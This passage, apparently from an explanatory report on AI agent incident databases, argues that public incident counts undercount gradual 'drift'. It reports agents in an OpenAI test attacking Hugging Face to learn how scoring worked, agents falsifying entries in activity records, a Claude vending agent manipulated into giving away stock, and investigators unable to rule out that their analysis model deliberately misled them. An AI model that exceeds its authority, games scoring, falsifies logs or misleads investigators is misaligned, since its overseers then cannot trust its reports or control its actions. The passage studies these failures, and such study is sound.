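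It could also be too low, because the researchers classified some relevant cases elsewhere. A Tesla driver who died in 2016 had used the car's automated steering regularly for months. On his last trip it was active for 37 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time, despite repeated warnings. He had gradually given up a role he was still required to perform, but the researchers classified the incident as unhealthy dependency, which mostly covers people's emotional attachment to chatbots.

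Accumulated behavioural drift is a change in the agent's own behaviour. In one case, customers spent three weeks persuading a Claude agent that ran an office vending business to lower its prices and give away stock, until the business failed. Authority over prices moved through the agent to the customers. The two coders, who classified incidents independently, agreed least on this type of incident, although their agreement was still fairly good.

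Reported boundary violations, in which a system goes beyond what its user understood the current task to include, outnumber reported cases of overextended authority by almost six to one. The researchers explicitly decline to draw inferences from such differences because the counts reflect which failures became public, so the ratio doesn't establish how common each kind of failure is.

### Why incident counts are a poor guide to drift

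The Hugging Face attack is well documented, so it is enough on its own to prove that agents in a test can harm an outside company. But like the histories of failed government systems, it can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen.

Drift is especially easy to undercount because the databases depend on cases becoming public. Suppose 1,000 companies leave an agent with permissions it no longer needs, and 1 percent of them have an accident serious enough for the press to report. Suppose also that agents openly disobey instructions at 100 companies, and half of those cases become public. The databases would contain 10 cases of forgotten permissions and 50 of disobedience, although forgotten permissions were ten times as common.

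The databases also rarely record how many actions the agent took after a person was last involved, whether there was an approval step, or whether anyone could undo the result. A study of drift would need these details. The researchers' search was incomplete too. They examined 280 of the records they had passed over and found that 23 qualified. If the rest are similar, the search missed about 230 incidents.

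Even a detailed investigation is limited by what a company lets outsiders examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The agreed period formally began on 26 June, but Wijk and colleagues say that virtually all their data came from 7 July or later. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or how training had produced the behaviour, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. They reported that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those they disclosed.

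These limits matter for drift because staff first noticed the agents' messages in late May. The independent evidence therefore shows in detail how the agents exceeded their authority, but only OpenAI's own account covers how supervision failed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a broader kind of inquiry that METR recommends, which would also establish which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR expects this could take weeks or months.

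Early accounts can also be wrong about what happened. In July, OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to obtain the test's solutions. Five weeks later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the scoring worked. A researcher who classified the incident from OpenAI's statement would have recorded a different goal.

Wijk and colleagues themselves had to delegate much of their analysis to AI. They had six days on site and about 1,300 records of agents' activity, many of them millions of tokens long. At least 96 contained entries that agents had falsified in small experiments. The investigators searched the records with GPT-5.6 Sol, although agents based on the same model had taken part in the attack. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that they sometimes didn't notice for a while, and they couldn't rule out that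 it had deliberately misled them. They checked what they could but had to defer to it substantially, because they could not have done the work in the time available without AI.
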